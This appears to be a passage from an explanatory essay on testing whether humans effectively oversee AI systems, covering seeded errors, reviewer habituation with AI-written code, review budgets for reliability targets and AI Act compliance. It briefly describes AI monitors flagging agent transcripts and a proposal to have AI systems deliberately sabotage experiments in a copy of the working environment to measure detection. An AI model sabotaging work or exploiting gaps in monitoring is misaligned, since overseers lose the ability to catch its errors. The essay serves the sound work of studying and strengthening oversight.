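Blind second review finds the errors the tool actually makes and shows how often radiologists reject correct results, but it finds errors slowly. A tenth of the hospital's scans is 24 a day. Reading them takes 96 minutes, and about one has a wrong result. Collecting 100 wrong results would take nearly three months.

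A hospital could speed this up by sampling more heavily where errors are likely. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye and Lyu, 2026) presents a method that directs human checks to the tasks where they add the most information. In one test, it matched the accuracy of spreading checks evenly while using up to 22.7% fewer human labels, but in another it used only 4.5% fewer. The method estimates quantities from AI predictions rather than judging overseers, so the reduction for a hospital might differ.

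Outcomes are a better standard for bleeds than for hiring. An employer eventually learns if someone it hired was unsuitable, but it never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out, it is hard to show that an overseer was biased without knowing the right outcome. Complaints don't make up for this missing information, because applicants may not know how to object or may fear that objecting will count against them.

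Logs of time and effort are mainly useful for spotting checks that can't have been careful. A median of 20 seconds per head scan would be alarming, but four minutes would be only mildly reassuring.

All these measures can also miss errors that never reach an overseer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reviewers receive. If only 30% of a system's errors reach reviewers and they catch 90% of those, they catch 27% of all errors. The share that reaches people can be tiny. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them.

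### What airports have learned from seeded errors

Airports have used seeded errors for at least two decades. Guns and bombs are so rare in passengers' bags that screeners get little practice at finding them and almost no feedback. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real bag. The system records whether the screener notices the weapon, then gives the screener feedback.

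*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that EU rules attach consequences to screeners' results. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the inserted threats. This probably overstates how well they would detect real ones. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they considered 34% unrealistic, a figure adjusted for how the researchers chose the images. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. Screeners rated 65% of the images unrealistic when the weapon appeared among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it appeared inside a bag.

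The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on inserted threats also do better on a separate certification test. As with laboratory results, a hospital should trust the difference between two shifts' catch rates more than the exact rate for either shift.

The organisation that runs the tests can also distort them. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports submitted no results from threat image projection, partly because new X-ray machines had software problems and the TSA had therefore switched the tests off.

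The TSA also sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items. When an outside contractor ran these covert tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had in tests run by local staff. Officials suspected the local tests were not staying secret, since some airports struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after headquarters discussed the findings with local managers. In 2017, government inspectors again found deficiencies in screeners' performance, according to a later GAO report.

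A hospital faces the same temptation if the department that bought the tool also tests its radiologists. Someone outside the department should choose the seeded scans and keep the results. Radiologists should know that tests happen, but not when. The software should reveal each test as soon as the radiologist signs the report, and discard the report before it reaches a ward.

Pausing the tests on busy nights protects patients, but the hospital then measures oversight only when oversight is easiest. The hospital could compromise by inserting very few test scans on those nights and reporting the results separately.

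For AI agents, a seeded error can be a series of actions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws in a copy of the working environment, then measuring how many of these actions the organisation detects. It rates the feasibility of this test as low to moderate, partly because the copy has to resemble real work.

The placement of the error matters too. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically appeared about a fifth of the way through a run, and in 72% of runs something in the record contradicted it before the failure. A realistic test would therefore put the fault early in the log and build later steps on it, rather than put an obvious mistake on the last line, where it would be too easy to catch.

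### Do people who review AI-written code become less careful?

Public software projects keep detailed records of people checking AI's work. When a coding agent finishes a change, it submits a pull request, which a person can approve, comment on or send back. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews from about seven months in 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The table compares the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

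| | First tenth | Last tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points and the number of comments fell by 22%. Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second half gives a smaller increase in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

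Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers learned that the agents deserved more trust, they were overloaded, or they got used to approving and inspected the code less. They favour the third, habituation, and think a growing workload made it worse. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they interpret as pull requests waiting longer in the queue and reviewers spending less time inspecting them. But the data don't show how long anyone spent reading the code.

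Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient about everything. This pattern would be expected if reviewers were becoming habituated to AI agents, but also if the agents were getting better.

All the main agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality, so better code could explain the rise in approval. They argue against this explanation, noting that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date once they accounted for experience. This evidence is weaker than it appears because a reviewer's experience grows as time passes, and the two effects are hard to separate when the typical reviewer wrote only 17 reviews. Reviewers who also give the agents their tasks may have learned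 to write better instructions, which would improve the code as they gained experience.

Other data make better code a plausible explanation. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that accepted pull requests from agents were less likely to introduce bugs than those from people, although most of the differences were not statistically significant. The agents' bug rate also fell significantly between the second and third of the four periods compared. If careless reviewers were letting more bad code through, one would expect that rate to rise.

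Reviewers' comments fell, and those whose approval rate rose the most also tended to cut their comments the most. This could be a sign of habituation, but it could also mean that the code had fewer faults. People comment mainly when they find something to criticise, so if the code improves, even a reviewer who reads every line will approve more and comment less.

A follow-up on the same data, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), analysed 10,104 of the comments and found no steady decline in how specific, varied or actionable they were. Their average length hardly changed, from 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews to 17.5 in the last. These results further weaken the case for habituation but don't rule it out, because reviewers were still writing fewer comments, and a reviewer could skip some of the code and still comment well on the rest.

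The mix of pull requests being reviewed may also have changed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026. If projects began to review routine changes that they used to merge without review, reviewers would approve more and comment less even if they were just as careful as before. This too is only a possibility, because the periods covered by the two studies only partly overlap.

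The rise in approval is real, but habituation has not been proven to be the cause. The records can't settle the question because an approval rate, like an override rate, depends on both the reviewers and the quality of what they review. Seeded defects could settle it, because reviewers who have become careless should catch a smaller share of the same kinds of defect as they gain experience, while the share should hold steady if their trust is justified. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, refusals fell over a session, which suggests that habituation happens with short permission prompts. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on pull request review, which is a different task.

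### How much review a reliability target requires

A catch rate becomes more useful when an organisation knows how many cases people have to review to reach a given level of reliability. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated this for 16 AI systems that audit patient records. A typical audit asks whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gives a verdict and states its confidence. The hospital accepts verdicts above a chosen confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

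*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *a*<sub>h</sub>

where *c* is the share of verdicts accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *a*<sub>h</sub> is the share of reviewed cases that end with the right verdict.

The researchers used 375 cases to set each threshold and another 375 to test it. A system qualified only if the lower end of its 95% confidence range reached the target of 76%. The table shows four of the 16.

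| System | Right without review | Cases sent to a person | Estimated reliability | Reviewer success needed to qualify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | Cannot qualify |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human work because its confidence is a worse guide to which verdicts are wrong. GLM-5.2 appears to meet the target with very little review, but that estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

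These figures give a rough estimate of how much review it takes to improve reliability. With Sonnet 5, reviewing 29.6 cases in every hundred yields about 13 more right verdicts, or one for every 2.3 reviews. With GPT-5.4, each additional right verdict takes 3.9 reviews. If a review took ten minutes, each additional right verdict would take 23 minutes with Sonnet 5 and 39 with GPT-5.4. The comparison is approximate because the accuracy and reliability figures come from different halves of the data. Whether the improvement justifies the time depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) includes this harm in its cost formula as a penalty for each error the system makes without review.

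However, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers get 90% of cases right and did not observe any clinicians. If the true rate were 70%, the estimated reliability would fall to about 80% with Sonnet 5 and 75% with GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 would miss the target. Reviewers could well fall short of 90%, since they receive the cases the system finds hardest. *Beyond accuracy* has the same gap, because it tested which outputs would go to reviewers but not what reviewers did with them.

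The assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time also limits what any system can achieve. If a system is right less often than that on the verdicts it handles alone, no amount of review can raise overall reliability above 90%. To meet a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people, largely because the researchers added a five-point safety margin when choosing the threshold.

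Even in the best arrangement, no one reviews most of the remaining errors. With Sonnet 5, a thousand audits would produce about 144 wrong verdicts. Clinicians would be responsible for about 30, and the hospital would have accepted the other 114 without review. Better reviewers could not prevent those 114, so the hospital would also need to check a random sample of the verdicts it accepts without review.

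### Checklists or experiments

An organisation that has measured all this still has to convince a regulator. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer and colleagues describe two opposite ways of checking whether oversight meets the AI Act.

One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that overseers have had training, that someone has told them about automation bias and that the system has a stop button. Auditors already work this way, and small firms can afford it. But, as with the controls that Buscemi and colleagues list, an organisation can pass every item while its overseers miss most errors. The list can also grow indefinitely, for example to include overseers' skills or maximum shift length.

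The other is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time and researchers count the problems the overseers detect and correct. This tests what the law is meant to achieve. It requires people who know how to design such studies, and organisations may have to repeat it in each workplace and after each important change.

Experiments also need a pass mark, and neither the AI Act nor the published contents list of the draft European standard sets one. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best design. A cautious small firm may avoid a useful system because it can't tell what the law requires.

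They suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. If the training certificates are in order and the stop button works, nothing prompts anyone to look further. It would be better to base the need for an experiment on the possible harm, as in staged testing, so that a tool that can miss a bleed always needs one.

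### How many errors a test needs

Cost is the strongest argument against experiments, and much of it comes from sample size. If overseers catch a share *H* of *n* wrong outputs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*H* × (1 − *H*) / *n*)

A catch rate of 70% measured on 100 errors has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 61% to 79%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points requires about 323 errors.

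The table shows what this means for the hospital if each scan takes four minutes to read. In a separate trial with a realistic error rate of 5%, radiologists also have to read 19 correct results for every wrong one. If the hospital instead inserts the errors into normal work, the correct results are scans that somebody has to read anyway.

| Wrong results tested | Margin at a 70% catch rate | Reading time in a separate trial | Extra reading time in normal work |
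| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 points | 27 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 100 | 9 points | 133 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 323 | 5 points | 431 hours | 22 hours |
| 897 | 3 points | 1,196 hours | 60 hours |

Seeding errors in normal work therefore takes about a twentieth of the reading time, but it is slower. At two seeded scans a day, 323 scans take more than five months. It also can't replace a trial before release, because real patients already depend on the results once the system is in use.

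The formula underestimates the margin of error when a few people each judge many cases, because some people judge better than others. If ten radiologists judge the 323 errors and 5% of the variation in results comes from differences between them, the margin grows from 5 points to about 8. Recruiting more radiologists reduces the margin more than giving the same ten more scans.

A pass mark also has to allow for chance. To show with 95% confidence that their true catch rate is at least 70%, overseers have to catch at least 78 of 100 errors. A team whose true rate is 80% would fail about a quarter of the time. A regulator who accepted 70 out of 100 would often pass teams whose true rate is below 70%. Including more errors in the test reduces both problems.

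Detecting a decline takes even larger samples. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the catch rate has dropped from 80% to 70%, a hospital needs about 290 errors before the change and 290 after it.

Few deployers could do this alone, so it makes sense to divide the work. The provider could run one large trial across several hospitals, and each hospital could then test its own radiologists on about 30 errors. The local result would have a margin of error of around 16 percentage points, which is too wide to confirm a catch rate of 70%, but the test would usually detect a rate as low as 30%.

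### What a developer can put in a compliance file today

A provider can start collecting evidence before the standard is final. Under VDE's guide, the technical documentation should already include an assessment of oversight measures, and the table lists what a developer could add now.

| Part of the file | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Design | The risk scenarios with their time limits and pass marks, and a completed template like the one from Gaube and colleagues |
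| The system alone | Its error rate on recent cases, separately for each important kind of error |
| Trial with overseers | Catch rate and false-alarm rate with their margins, the number and experience of the overseers, the time per case and the share of outputs that were wrong |
| Controls | Dated tests of the override and the stop function, including the ones that failed |
| Monitoring in use | Results of seeded errors and second reviews, who ran them, and any periods without data |
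| Responsibility | Who wrote the assessment, who can challenge it and which result triggers action |
| Changes | The exact version tested, and the changes that make the result invalid |

Chatrath and colleagues offer a sensible rule for the last row. If only an assumption changes, such as the target or reviewers' expected success, the team can recalculate from its existing records. If the definition of a correct output changes, the team can rescore those records, provided they contain enough detail. A material change to the agent, its tools or the kinds of case it handles requires a new test.

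The file should report weak results as openly as good ones. For the invented hospital, with its targets of 90% for correcting wrong results and 2% for spoiling correct ones, an entry after six months of use might read:

> Twenty radiologists judged 320 seeded errors during their normal work, averaging four minutes a scan. They caught 250, or 78% (95% interval 72% to 84%, allowing for differences between radiologists). They also wrongly changed 3% (1% to 5%) of 1,000 correct results, according to a blind second review. A team from another hospital chose the seeded scans. The test did not include scans taken after surgery. Their catch rate was below the required 90%, so a second radiologist now reads every unflagged scan of a patient who takes blood thinners. The hospital will repeat the test after the next software update, or in six months if there is none.

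Unlike a ticked box beside "effective human oversight", every line of this entry gives a regulator something specific to question. The regulator could ask, for example, why the test left out scans taken after surgery. The entry also shows that 78% was measured and 90% was a target set beforehand, which makes it harder for the hospital to argue later that 78% was good enough all along. It doesn't prove that the hospital complies, since the law sets no catch rate.
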